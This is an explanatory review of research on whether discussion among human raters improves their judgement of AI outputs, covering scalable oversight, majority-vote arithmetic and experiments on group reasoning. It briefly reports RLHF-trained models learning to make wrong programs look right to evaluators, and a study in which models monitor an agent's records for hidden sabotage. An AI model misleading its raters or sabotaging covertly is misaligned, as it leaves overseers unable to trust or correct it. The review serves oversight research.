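# Whether discussion among human raters improves their judgement of AI outputs they cannot fully check

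## The question and how an improvement is measured

Companies that build AI systems rely on human raters to mark answers right or wrong, choose the better of two replies, or flag unsafe actions. The companies use these verdicts to train new models and to help assess whether a model is safe to use. Raters mostly work alone, and their verdicts are added up afterwards. In deliberation, raters exchange reasons before giving a final verdict. This might let one rater's good point correct the others' mistake, or let one rater's confident mistake spread. The outcome matters most for work that raters cannot fully check, which AI systems now produce in large amounts.

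*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks two AI systems for a photo gallery website and must judge which did better. Both produce long blocks of code that look competent, and a reader can hardly tell which is better, but running them shows at once that one displays a clean grid of pictures and the other falls short. The paper cites earlier studies in which people often misjudged the correctness of programs they had not run, and it presents a platform on which users run both programs before voting. Running the programs works for a gallery, whose faults show on the screen. It helps much less when a program fails only on rare inputs or has a security hole, and a rater who cannot code has little to go on but appearances.

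Developers use such verdicts to train AI through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the AI to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. For programs, this process measures only whether people think they work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments in which this training raised evaluators' approval of programs by 14.3% but barely changed how often the programs were correct. Evaluators also confidently approved more wrong outputs. Correctness did improve when the researchers used a better reward signal, which indicates that the problem was the signal rather than the training method. The models in those experiments are now old, but stronger models have more ways to make wrong outputs look right.

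Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find that every stage of training involves human judgement, from choosing data to auditing finished systems. They list "expertise-limited verification" as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with biased judgement, contested values, limited attention and limited counterfactual reasoning.

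### The problem as AISI states it

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants research on whether discussion among raters improves their judgement. It lists the question in *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for work on AI control and alignment. AISI imagines a model that produces text, code or actions, and one or more raters who state preferences about them, with or without a level of confidence. Its two main assumptions are that each output has a quality that someone could in theory know, even if nobody can discern it at the time of rating, and that the model knows more about the task than the raters do.

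The assumption that an output has a knowable quality, or ground truth, excludes pure matters of taste. If two raters disagree because they want different things, neither is inaccurate. The assumption about the model's knowledge excludes the easier case in which an expert marks a beginner's work.

AISI treats the problem as one of mechanism design, where the aim is to find rules under which fallible judgements still produce good training signals. Its candidates include weighting verdicts by confidence, pooling them across raters (for which it cites an experiment on pairs by Bahrami and colleagues), giving raters more time, and letting them question the model. It also asks whether raters who can discuss their preferences before rating produce better-aligned models. It notes that discussion can have a disproportionately large effect on collective accuracy, citing a study of crowds by Navajas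 and colleagues, but leaves the question open.

AISI traces its list to Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Geoffrey Irving, who has since co-written the AISI paper on human judgement, was then at OpenAI with Amanda Askell. They argued that nobody knew whether people were good enough judges to align an AI, and that experiments on people could test this without waiting for better machines. Most of the paper concerns debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, but the last of its seven questions for social scientists is whether teams of judges do better if single judges are not good enough. They write that majority vote is the simplest option, but that having several people discuss an answer might be stronger. They also mention the Delphi technique, a structured procedure in which forecasters revise their estimates over several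 rounds.

Irving and Askell noted that scalable oversight is meant for questions with no other source of truth, where nobody can tell whether the method worked. They proposed starting with questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. Accuracy then means agreement with the experimenter's answer. Every result therefore concerns a stand-in for the real problem, and their main worry was that a scheme that in fact fails would do well in experiments. They had more hope for relative findings, which show that one procedure beats another, than for absolute ones. Whether discussion beats voting is a relative question.

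### Three procedures and a fair baseline

In a vote without discussion, each rater gives a verdict alone, and the experimenter combines the verdicts by taking the majority, averaging them or weighting them by confidence.

In discussion followed by private revision, each rater records a verdict, talks with the others, and then records a final verdict alone, which need not reflect the discussion. The experimenter counts the final verdicts. Irving and Askell describe a similar labelling experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which people answered separately, then pairs who disagreed talked and could update their answers. The experimenter can compare each rater's two verdicts to see who changed their answer and whether the change brought them closer to the truth.

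Under forced consensus the group must return a single answer, as many criminal juries must, so the record doesn't show whether any rater still thinks the others are wrong. The group also has to settle any dispute, whether by a good argument, an informal show of hands, or deference to whoever sounds most certain.

A group that discusses its answers can outperform a single rater even if the discussion did nothing, because the group has more people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on safety-related tasks, and combined three raters' separate answers to each item by taking the most common one. On questions about cultural knowledge, individual raters without AI help were right 60.2% of the time, and the vote of three was right 71.0% of the time. On factual questions,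 the vote raised accuracy from 71.2% to 80.4%. The gain was small when raters judged whether a household robot should carry out a task (82.9% to 84.7%). When they guessed which of two replies a user had preferred, the vote was slightly less accurate than individual raters (46.1% against 47.0%).

An experimenter who compared trios that talked with single raters on the cultural questions could attribute to discussion a gain of almost eleven points that comes from counting votes alone. Discussion should therefore be compared with a vote by the same raters, or at least by the same number of equally good raters.

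A difference in the number of raters can distort a comparison without being noticed. At one stage Shi and colleagues had about seven responses per factual question from raters without AI assistance and about three from raters with it. The larger panel voted more accurately because it was larger, which reversed the apparent effect of the assistant until they removed the surplus data. A ten-minute discussion among three people also uses half an hour of rater time, which could otherwise go to more independent verdicts on the same item or to verdicts on other items.

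### The arithmetic of a majority vote

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved in 1785 that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if its members judge independently and each is right more than half the time. Suppose three raters independently choose between two answers, one of them correct, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways and has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

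At *p* = 0.6 the sum is 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%. Five such raters reach 68.3%. At *p* = 0.4 the same formula gives 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2%, so the vote is less accurate than any single rater. Irving and Askell mention that voting amplifies both weakly good and weakly bad judgement.

If the raters' errors are fully correlated, meaning all three are right and wrong on the same items, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single rater. Adding a hundred more raters of the same kind would not change that.

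| Three raters, two possible answers | Majority is right | All three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 64.8% | 28% |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 35.2% | 28% |
| Fully correlated, each right 60% of the time | 60% | 100% |
| Fully correlated, each right 40% of the time | 40% | 100% |

Real raters fall somewhere between these extremes, even if they never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why secret ballots do not guarantee independence. Voters share evidence, concepts and methods, and sometimes a hot or noisy room, so what misleads one tends to mislead the others. For raters of AI outputs, the most obvious common cause is the output itself. A reassuring comment above a broken function, for example, could mislead all of them.

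Suppose three quarters of the items are plain, and each rater is right on 70% of them, while the remaining quarter are misleading, and each rater is right on only 30%. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall. A vote of three raters is right 64.2% of the time, close to the result for independent raters. But as the group grows, its accuracy approaches a limit of 75%, because the majority in a large group is right on nearly all of the plain items and wrong on nearly all of the misleading ones. Training on human approval may well make this worse, since it rewards the AI for misleading outputs.

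Real ratings show signs of the same pattern. The committees of Shi and colleagues were right on 62.5% of items overall but on only 36.7% of the items that the AI model Claude Sonnet got wrong, where a human check would have been useful. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the related point that human safety researchers share biases, and that an assessment that treats their errors as independent could be badly flawed even if no single piece of evidence is wrong.

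### Agreement is not accuracy

Discussion can raise *p*, because raters hear facts and arguments they had missed. It can also make their errors more correlated, because they have all heard the same persuasive colleague. Suppose three independent raters are each right 60% of the time, so that their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. If discussion raises each rater's accuracy to 63% but brings them to the same verdict every time, the group is right only 63% of the time, even though every rater has improved. If discussion ends in complete agreement, it has to raise these raters' accuracy by 4.8 points just to match their original majority vote.

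For this reason, a rise in agreement is poor evidence that discussion worked. In the table, independent raters who are right 60% of the time are unanimous exactly as often as those who are right 40% of the time. Requiring consensus guarantees full agreement. Raters can also agree on a wrong answer without any discussion. On a set of truth-teller puzzles, Shi and colleagues found cases in which two of the three raters, working separately, had given the same incorrect answer, "unknown" for every part. Because "unknown" is an easy default, two raters can each fall back on it and appear to form a majority.

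To tell the cases apart, researchers must use ground truth to compare how often the group was right after discussion with how often a vote of its members would have been right without discussion.

### Two gaps in expertise

What discussion can add depends on what each rater knows. Irving and Askell give the example of deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which takes detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. A doctor and a lawyer on the same panel have an expertise gap, since each knows things the other does not. Discussion is an obvious way to share that knowledge, as long as the person who lacks it can recognise it when someone else offers it.

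They also consider questions that call for deeper expertise than any human has, where the gap is between the AI and all of its raters. Three people who cannot tell whether a proof is sound may, by discussing it, notice a contradiction that each would have missed, but discussion cannot give them knowledge that none of them has. AISI's problem statement is about this second gap, while much of the evidence on group discussion comes from experiments with the first. Both gaps can occur together. If one programmer and two novices rate code that is too difficult even for the programmer, the novices' trust in their colleague would make the panel agree more without making it much better at judging the code.

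These situations, and the many between them, differ in what psychologists call demonstrability, which is how readily a person who holds the correct answer can show others that it is correct. Demonstrability is highest for logic puzzles whose solution almost anyone accepts after hearing it explained. It is lower for estimates and for medical or scientific judgements, where a rater may be right and have no way to prove it. It is lowest for arguments, some of them written by AI systems, with a flaw that no rater in the group can find.

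## Logic puzzles and labelling tasks, where a good argument can be recognised

Discussion produces some of its clearest gains on puzzles that most people get wrong alone but understand once somebody explains them. The best known is the card-selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The task is to say which cards a person needs to turn over to find out whether the rule holds.

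Most people choose A and 4, or only A, but the right answer is A and 7. A group member who has worked this out can point out that a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule. She can then explain that nothing on the back of the 4 could break it, because a vowel would fit the rule and the rule does not apply to consonants. The others do not have to trust her, since they can imagine each card turned over and see that she is right.

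Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 70% to 80% of participants solved the task when they discussed it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone, according to the opening review in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* by Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014). Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found a smaller gain, from 9% to 50%.

Voting could not have produced these results. If five people each have a 20% chance of solving the puzzle, a majority will be right only about 6% of the time. But at least one of them will be right 67% of the time, and if that person always convinces the others, the group will also be right 67% of the time. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins".

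### What makes an answer demonstrable

Laughlin and Ellis (1986) called problems "intellective" if people can prove the answer correct within a shared system of words or mathematics. Judgmental problems, such as estimating a quantity by eye, are at the other end of the scale. They set out four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable. The group must agree on the system, for example the rules of arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. The members who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right answer when someone proposes it. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to show the others why it is correct.

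Demonstrability therefore depends on the group as well as the problem. A short proof may be demonstrable among mathematicians but not among the people a company hires to rate it. The last condition also matters when raters choose between only two options. A rater who guesses has an even chance of being right but, as Trouche and colleagues point out, someone who found the answer by luck has no argument to offer.

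### Arguments or confidence

People who solve a puzzle may also be more confident, so a group could reach the right answer by following its most confident member. This would help raters much less, because it would fail whenever the most confident person was wrong. Trouche and colleagues ran four experiments to tell the two explanations apart.

They first gave 42 students in Paris three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs 5. After answering, each student read one printed argument by an earlier participant, with no phrases expressing confidence, such as "it's obvious". Students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one 40 times and switched 18 times (45%). Students with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one 35 times and never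 switched.

The next experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that nobody can tell, because they are not told whether Linda is married. Of 166 online participants who gave this wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched after reading one argument for the right answer, and 62 of those could then justify it properly. The more confident half of the 166 switched about as often as the less confident half (42% against 36%).

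The researchers also changed the question so that the same argument was no longer valid. Only one of the 26 people who had the correct answer to the new question was persuaded by the argument. This is encouraging for raters who face fluent but faulty reasoning, though the puzzle was short enough to check every step.

People have more chance to show how confident they are in a real discussion. In the third experiment, students in Neuchâtel answered the Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five, which had to reach a consensus. The share of correct answers rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 of the 22 groups analysed, at least one member had solved the puzzle beforehand, and all 11 groups adopted the right answer. In four of those 11, the most confident member had initially been wrong. Three other groups found the right answer although none of their members had started with it.

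Discussion also did better than a majority vote could have. In 11 of the 22 groups nobody had the right answer before the discussion, and in another five a single solver faced colleagues who all agreed on the same wrong one. A majority vote would have been wrong in all 16 of these groups, so it could have been right in at most six, whereas 14 groups were right after discussion.

Fewer students had understood the puzzle than the consensus suggested. When the students later worked alone on two new puzzles of the same type, 39% got both right, including 31 of the 55 whose group had reached the correct answer. The other 24 may have accepted an answer they could not reproduce.

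In a final experiment, 151 French ten-year-olds behaved much like the adults on two arithmetic problems. In 12 groups the child with the right answer was not the most confident member, and 11 of those groups still answered correctly. The exception was a third problem, about the profit from buying and selling the same item several times, which only four of seven such groups answered correctly. The children who were right had sound reasons and the sums were simple, but Trouche and colleagues suggest that these children may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate whose wrong answer felt obvious.

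Trouche and colleagues chose problems on which arguments were most likely to matter, so their results show what people can do in good conditions. Earlier experiments with easy mathematical problems were less favourable. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) observed 12 pairs in which the more confident person was wrong, and seven adopted that person's answer. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that people who were the only group members with the right answer but lacked confidence sometimes never mentioned it, so the group could not benefit even though the answer was easy to demonstrate.

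### Seeing answers without reasons

A company could skip discussion if raters benefited as much from seeing each other's verdicts. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) tested this with 226 students in 12 groups of about 19. The students first worked alone on the bat-and-ball and Linda puzzles for several minutes. Students in half of the groups then talked with their neighbours, while those in the other half could look at their neighbours' answers but not speak.

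In the talking groups, the right answer spread quickly, even when as few as two of 14 people had it at first. In the silent groups, correct answers increased no faster than when the students had worked alone. This makes sense for a puzzle that most people get wrong, since students who look at others' answers mostly see the same mistake. In one talking group, nobody had the right answer before or after the discussion.

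For an answer to spread through a large group, people who have just changed their minds must be able to persuade others. Claidière and colleagues tested this online with a chain of eight generations of participants. Each generation read arguments from the previous one, which the researchers chose from the complete arguments written by people who had started out wrong. The arguments were as persuasive at the end of the chain as at the beginning, and many people had rebuilt the reasoning in their own words. In a related experiment, 26 people were convinced by an incomplete argument, and 18 of them then wrote a complete one. However, incomplete arguments persuaded fewer people than complete ones (22% against 50%).

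### One counterargument at a time: MicroTalk

Rating AI outputs usually resembles labelling more than puzzle-solving. Labellers apply written guidelines to untidy examples, and the guidelines do not always determine the right label. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) tried to add argument to this work without requiring two people to be online at the same time.

In one labelling task, paid workers read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a certain person had lived in a certain place. Researchers use such labels to train software that extracts facts from text, a task known as relation extraction. Under the official rules, a worker may conclude that a national official has lived in the country they serve, but may not use facts from outside the sentence. One sentence mentioned "Bush and his secretary of state". A good justification was that a man with a secretary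 of state must be president, so the rule about national officials applies. Another worker gave only the weaker justification that Bush was president, which is true but relies on outside knowledge.

MicroTalk has three steps. In *Assess*, a worker answers the question. In *Justify*, the worker writes a reason for the answer if the system doesn't already have one for that answer. In *Reconsider*, a worker who disagrees with an earlier worker reads that person's argument and keeps or changes their own answer. Workers cannot reply to arguments, and a computer combines their final answers.

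Drapeau and colleagues compared MicroTalk with independent answers that cost the same in total. On 20 difficult sentences, a simple majority vote was right 58% of the time. Weighting each worker's answers by their reliability, estimated with a statistical method called expectation maximisation, raised this to 64%. Hiring more workers barely helped, because most of them made the same mistakes. MicroTalk reached 84% with selected workers and the same weighting method.

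That is a large gain over voting, but factors other than argument may have contributed. In a separate experiment, workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, and workers who also justified and reconsidered their answers were right 71% of the time. The second group was already right 66% of the time before seeing any counterargument. More than half of the difference may therefore come from having to write down a reason, or from careless workers dropping out, a possibility Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out.

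The selection of workers also mattered. In an early version, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong one after reading a good argument. Drapeau and colleagues tried several ways of finding workers who could tell the difference, and settled on using a readability formula to select those who wrote more complex justifications. These workers improved from 63% to 78% when they reconsidered their answers. But the researchers applied the filter after the experiment, having looked for one that worked. When three of them tried the same kind of filter in pilots for a later system, it did not raise the quality of the workers.

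Better-written arguments did not make workers more discerning. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time when the researchers wrote the counterarguments and 20% of the time when other workers wrote them, but about the same proportion of changes led to the right answer. In another early test, workers who saw arguments for both sides before answering were no more accurate than workers who saw none.

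Another reason for doubt is that the correct answer for all 20 sentences was that the person had lived in the place. Anything that made workers readier to say yes would have raised their scores, whether or not they had judged the arguments well. An experiment in which half the correct answers were no would have been a better test.

### Live argument: Cicero

Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019), in *Cicero*, replaced the single written counterargument with a live text chat. This is the labelling experiment that Irving and Askell cite. Workers first answered alone, and then pairs who disagreed discussed the question. Each pair argued for as long as they found it useful, and could leave without agreeing. A worker could discuss the same question with several partners in turn, so someone convinced by a worker in the minority could then convince others.

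The format suits what psychologists know about productive discussion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that groups improve when their members share an incentive to be right but disagree about something. A chat also lets people respond to each other's specific mistakes. In one exchange, a worker pointed out that Louisiana is not a country, so the rule about national officials could not apply.

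Chen and colleagues compared Cicero with MicroTalk's one-shot method on 23 relation-extraction questions, most of them from the MicroTalk experiments. Cicero's live discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for one-shot argument. The researchers coded the chats and attributed 79% of the changes of mind to a partner's argument and most of the rest to a better understanding of the rules.

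Those are gains for individuals, but a fair test compares discussion with a vote. After combining the workers' answers, Chen and colleagues found that Cicero was about 5 points more accurate than one-shot argument, even at equal cost. For voting without argument, they relied on the earlier experiments, where accuracy levelled off at about 65% on similar questions. They did not report how accurate a vote of Cicero's own workers would have been before the discussions. Most of Cicero's questions came from MicroTalk, so it had the same problem that the right answer was nearly always yes.

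Their second task, based on the word-association game Codenames, did not have this weakness. Workers had to choose the candidate word that fitted a positive clue but no negative clue. In a training example the candidates were *business*, *card* and *knot*, the positive clues were *suit* and *tie*, and the negative clues were *corporation* and *speed*. All three candidates fit a positive clue, but a business is a corporation and a knot is a unit of speed, which leaves *card*. Someone who has missed the nautical meaning of *knot* will usually accept it as soon as someone points it out. The researchers also kept only questions on which expert testers agreed on the best answer and on what was wrong with the others.

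On these questions accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. The result comes from only 12 workers and seven questions, and the workers were paid extra if they held the right answer at the end of a discussion. Chen and colleagues did not compare discussion with a vote. If the workers' errors were independent, more than half of 12 workers with 66.7% accuracy would be right on a given question 82% of the time. The right word would get the most votes even more often, because the real questions had seven to ten candidates and the wrong votes could be split among them. Discussion may still have beaten voting, but probably by much less than 32 points.

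Chen and colleagues gave applicants an interactive tutorial and a quiz, and only 43% to 64% passed, depending on the experiment. They gave each labelling rule a short name so that workers could cite it quickly. They also trained workers to argue. For the relation task, each trainee picked the best justification from a list and then read why the others failed, for example because they cited no rule or inferred too much. Pilot discussions without this preparation had often been unproductive. The team did not also run the final experiment without the training, so nobody knows how much of the gain the training explains.

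Live discussion was also slow. An average Cicero discussion of a relation question took 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds for a one-shot reconsideration. Chen and colleagues recommend live discussion only for the hardest questions or for high-stakes decisions, and accept that a developer who needs training data may do better to buy more labels, even if they are noisier.

According to Chen and colleagues, Ho and Yin (2018) also found, in *Working in Pairs*, that paid workers produced better work when they could communicate with a partner.

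### Which disagreements discussion can settle

Workers might improve simply because they look at a question twice or learn that others disagree. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues separated these effects from the effect of discussion in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018). They used the relation task and a more subjective one, in which workers judged whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic.

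In the main condition, workers labelled texts alone and then joined groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Each group discussed the case in two rounds of text chat, and then each member privately chose a final label or marked the case as irresolvable. In one comparison condition, workers reconsidered their labels without new information. In another, they learned how the others had voted but could not talk to them.

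On the relation task, workers were significantly more accurate after discussion than before it, and more accurate than either comparison group, neither of which improved detectably. This agrees with the results from the silent groups of Claidière and colleagues, and it is better evidence for the value of exchanging reasons than a simple before-and-after comparison. However, the analysis left out cases that workers marked as irresolvable, which may have removed some of the hardest ones. It also measured individual workers rather than group votes, so we cannot tell whether the vote of three people who had talked would be more accurate than that of three who had not.

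The study mainly examined which disagreements end in agreement. Groups were less likely to agree if their members thought the case was a matter of taste, the definition was vague, or the text contained contradictory evidence. Workers on the relation task often said that returning to the written definition had settled the dispute, while some on the sarcasm task complained that they had no definition. Yet the sarcasm groups were not significantly less likely to agree. The sarcasm task also had no ground truth, so their agreement cannot be used to judge their accuracy.

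Schaekermann and colleagues were surprised to find that the more evenly the members of a group shared the talking, the less likely they were to agree, and the less likely they were to be right if they did agree. One possible reason is that someone with a decisive argument does most of the talking and the others soon accept it.

The researchers also looked for groupthink, the tendency to go along with the majority. Groups that started two against one ended with the majority's label about half the time, which the researchers took as a sign that their procedure discouraged groupthink. This is weak evidence, because the other outcomes include unresolved cases as well as those where the group adopted the minority's label. A better test would check whether groups followed the majority less often when it was wrong.

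In their most important result for difficult AI outputs, groups that reached agreement were more likely to be right when workers attributed their disagreement to missing context in the text, but more likely to be wrong when they attributed it to their own lack of expertise. The guidelines covered missing context by telling workers not to assume facts that the sentence did not contain, and anyone could reread the sentence to check.

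In the puzzle and labelling tasks where discussion helped, listeners could check the winning argument. Trouche and colleagues describe a study by Levin and Druyan (1993) in which they could not. Children discussed a physics problem that required distinguishing two kinds of speed, which they had probably never learned to do, and their answers got worse. The children with the wrong answer may well have had the more sensible-sounding arguments. A rater who finds an input that crashes an AI-written program can show it to colleagues who cannot code, and they will see the crash. If she tells them that the program's encryption is weak, they can only decide whether to trust her. Likewise, if the AI made an argument that nobody on the panel could check, the whole panel could only decide whether to trust the AI.

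## Estimates and lie detection, where nobody can prove the answer

Most people can roughly estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, but few could prove their answer without looking it up. Such questions are less demonstrable than logic puzzles because someone with a good answer can give reasons for it but no proof. Many rating tasks are similar, such as estimating how often a program will fail or judging whether a fluent medical answer is true.

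### A minute of talk in an auditorium

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes the crowd experiment that AISI cites. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in 2015, a speaker asked an audience of 5,180 people eight questions, including the height of the Eiffel Tower in metres. Each person had 20 seconds per question to write an estimate. The audience then formed groups of five, each with a sixth person who only recorded the group's answers. The speaker repeated four of the questions and gave the groups one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

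Before any discussion, the average of the whole audience's first estimates had 52% less error than individual estimates. But in the 280 groups with complete records, the average of just four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first estimates.

Averaging cancels out errors when some people guess too high and others too low, but if most people guess too low, the average will be too low however many take part. With 1,400 people, most of the remaining error is shared in this way. The group answers were less biased than the average of the members' first estimates, so a few group answers could be more accurate than a very large crowd.

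A fair test compares the groups' answers with the same people's separate answers. The combined answers of four groups beat the average of their 20 members, and those of three groups beat the average of their 15. But one group's answer was no better than the average of five people's first estimates, and two groups' combined answers were no better than the average of ten people's. A company that sent each AI output to one panel of five could therefore gain nothing over averaging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which tests panels of three or four judges, cites the experiment as evidence that collective intelligence emerges even in small groups. But the advantage over averaging appeared only when Navajas and colleagues combined several groups.

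People's final private estimates had 31% less error than their first ones, and averaging these final estimates worked better overall than averaging the group answers. Discussion had brought the estimates within each group closer together but pushed the groups further apart, so taking each person from a different group reduced the error by another 26% on average. Five people chosen this way beat the first estimates of the whole audience, although 25 people had to talk to produce those five estimates.

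A second chance to think cannot explain much of the gain. On the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging the second estimates instead of the first reduced the error by less than 3%. Navajas and colleagues also simulated seven simple ways groups might have combined their numbers, such as taking the median or adopting the most confident member's estimate. The real group answers were more accurate than all seven.

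The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 students and asked them how they had reached consensus. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students gave an average of 7.7 to "We shared arguments and reasoned together". Following whoever sounded most confident scored between 6.0 and 6.9, depending on the question, and averaging scored between 3.5 and 5.0. These ratings are weak evidence of what happened, because people may like to think that they reasoned. Even by the students' own account, confidence mattered a good deal.

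### Numbers without reasons

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) found much less benefit when people saw each other's estimates but could not talk. In Zurich, 144 students in sessions of 12 sat in separate cubicles and estimated facts such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for accurate estimates. Between rounds they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's estimates for others, and nothing for the rest.

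When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates became much more similar, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true answer ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and the students became more confident.

Lorenz and colleagues use a simple identity to describe the relation between a group's error and its members' errors:

*error of the group's average = average error of its members − spread of their estimates*

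All three quantities are squared distances. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two people guess 70 and 120. Their squared errors are 900 and 400, or 650 on average. The average guess is 95, which has a squared error of 25, and the spread around it is 625. If both people now adopt 95, their average squared error falls from 650 to 25, but the group's answer is still 95. An experimenter who looked only at individuals would see a large improvement, but a company could have got the same answer by averaging the original guesses.

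The students' collective error did fall slightly. Lorenz and colleagues suggest this was because seeing very high averages led students to raise their estimates, which happened to be the right direction. For the number of murders, the true figure was 198 and half of the first estimates were 170 or lower, but a few enormous guesses pulled the average up to 838.

Other researchers have found more benefit from this kind of feedback. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015), in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, were surprised by the Zurich result because Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) had found that both statistical feedback and arguments improved accuracy. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants and concluded that the effect depends jointly on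 how the first estimates are distributed and how centralised the network of influence is.

Discussion should still help more than exchanging numbers alone. If someone writes only "300 metres", the others cannot tell whether she guessed or remembers it from a guidebook, so they can do little more than move their estimates towards the middle. If she explains her estimate, they can judge how reliable it is. They can also combine what they know. If one person thinks the tower is about as tall as a hundred-storey building and another knows that a storey is about three metres high, together they can arrive at 300 metres even if both first guessed 150.

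The two experiments don't prove this, since they used different questions and different people. Navajas and colleagues had no groups that exchanged only numbers, so they could not measure how much exchanging reasons added.

### The same design with language models

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) made this comparison with three small AI models in place of people, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models separately estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar from a photograph, exchanged short chat messages until they agreed, then answered again separately. In another condition, they saw each other's numbers but did not chat. Seeing the numbers made the estimates more accurate, but chatting helped more. The agreed answers were also more accurate than the average of the same three models' first estimates, with a mean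 squared error of 0.164 against 0.195 on a logarithmic scale.

The agreed answers also beat averaging when the models reviewed scientific papers, forecast World Cup football results, and looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work. The sabotage task is the most similar to safety rating. The models scored 50 records for suspicious behaviour, and the agent had a hidden malicious goal in 25 of them. Discussion brought the scores closer to the truth in 19 of those 25. The analysis covered only the malicious records, where any rise in suspicion counts as an improvement, but the scores for the harmless records stayed low.

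Discussion did not improve the answers of three copies of the same model in the two tasks where the researchers tried it. In three of the four tasks, the best single model was more accurate than the group of different models, though which model was best changed from task to task. Human raters differ more from each other than copies of a model do, but people with the same training and instructions may also learn little from each other.

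### When the answer is yes or no

Many ratings are binary, such as accepting or rejecting an answer or choosing the better of two replies. Raters who disagree about a number can settle on one in between, but with a binary rating they can agree only if someone changes sides. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, argue that this will usually be someone in the minority, so the initial majority tends to grow whether it is right or wrong.

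They tested this with online groups of 20 people. One question was whether more or less than 60% of Americans think that science and technology improve our lives. Participants voted, saw how the others had voted, and could then change their votes. In the 33 groups where most people were right at first, the share of correct votes rose by 9.3 percentage points on average. In the 26 groups where most people were wrong, it fell by 6.3 points. In one group, the share of votes for the wrong answer grew from 53% to 74%.

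If discussion only enlarges the existing majority, the group's verdict stays the same, so a company that counts only the majority loses no accuracy. But if an 11 to 9 vote becomes 15 to 5, the item looks fairly safe, and the company loses the warning that it is doubtful and might need an expert. If the company trains a model on each rater's vote separately, the items that most raters got wrong will have even more wrong labels.

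Becker and colleagues show that letting raters exchange estimates before they vote can also fail. Suppose five raters estimate what percentage of a set of tests a program passes. The true figure is 70%, and the company accepts any program that passes at least half. After the raters see each other's estimates, they all move their estimates towards the middle.

| Rater | First estimate | First vote | Final estimate | Final vote |
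|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | Reject | 42 | Reject |
| B | 35 | Reject | 44 | Reject |
| C | 40 | Reject | 46 | Reject |
| D | 55 | Accept | 49 | Reject |
| E | 80 | Accept | 64 | Accept |
| Average or majority | 48 | Reject, 3 to 2 | 49 | Reject, 4 to 1 |

Four of the five raters are now closer to the truth, and so is the group's average. But the majority for the wrong verdict has grown, because rater D's estimate has crossed the threshold. The company would also reject the program if it went by the average, but an average of 49 would show that the decision is close. The vote makes the decision look clearer than it did before.

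Becker and colleagues found a real example in data from an earlier experiment, in which people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. At first, 74% of the estimates were below 600. After people saw each other's estimates, 84% were below 600, even though the average estimate improved from 435 to 466.

According to their model, the majority shrinks only if the dividing line lies between the group's initial median and its final average. The model correctly predicted whether the majority would grow or shrink in 76% to 84% of cases across three earlier datasets. One of these came from Gürçay and colleagues, whose participants could chat freely and see each other's confidence, yet the pattern was much the same. Becker and colleagues therefore recommend that groups discuss and average numerical estimates where they can, and vote independently where they must vote. They accept that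 a minority with a convincing argument can win over a majority, as people who had solved the logic puzzles did, but they expect this to be rare.

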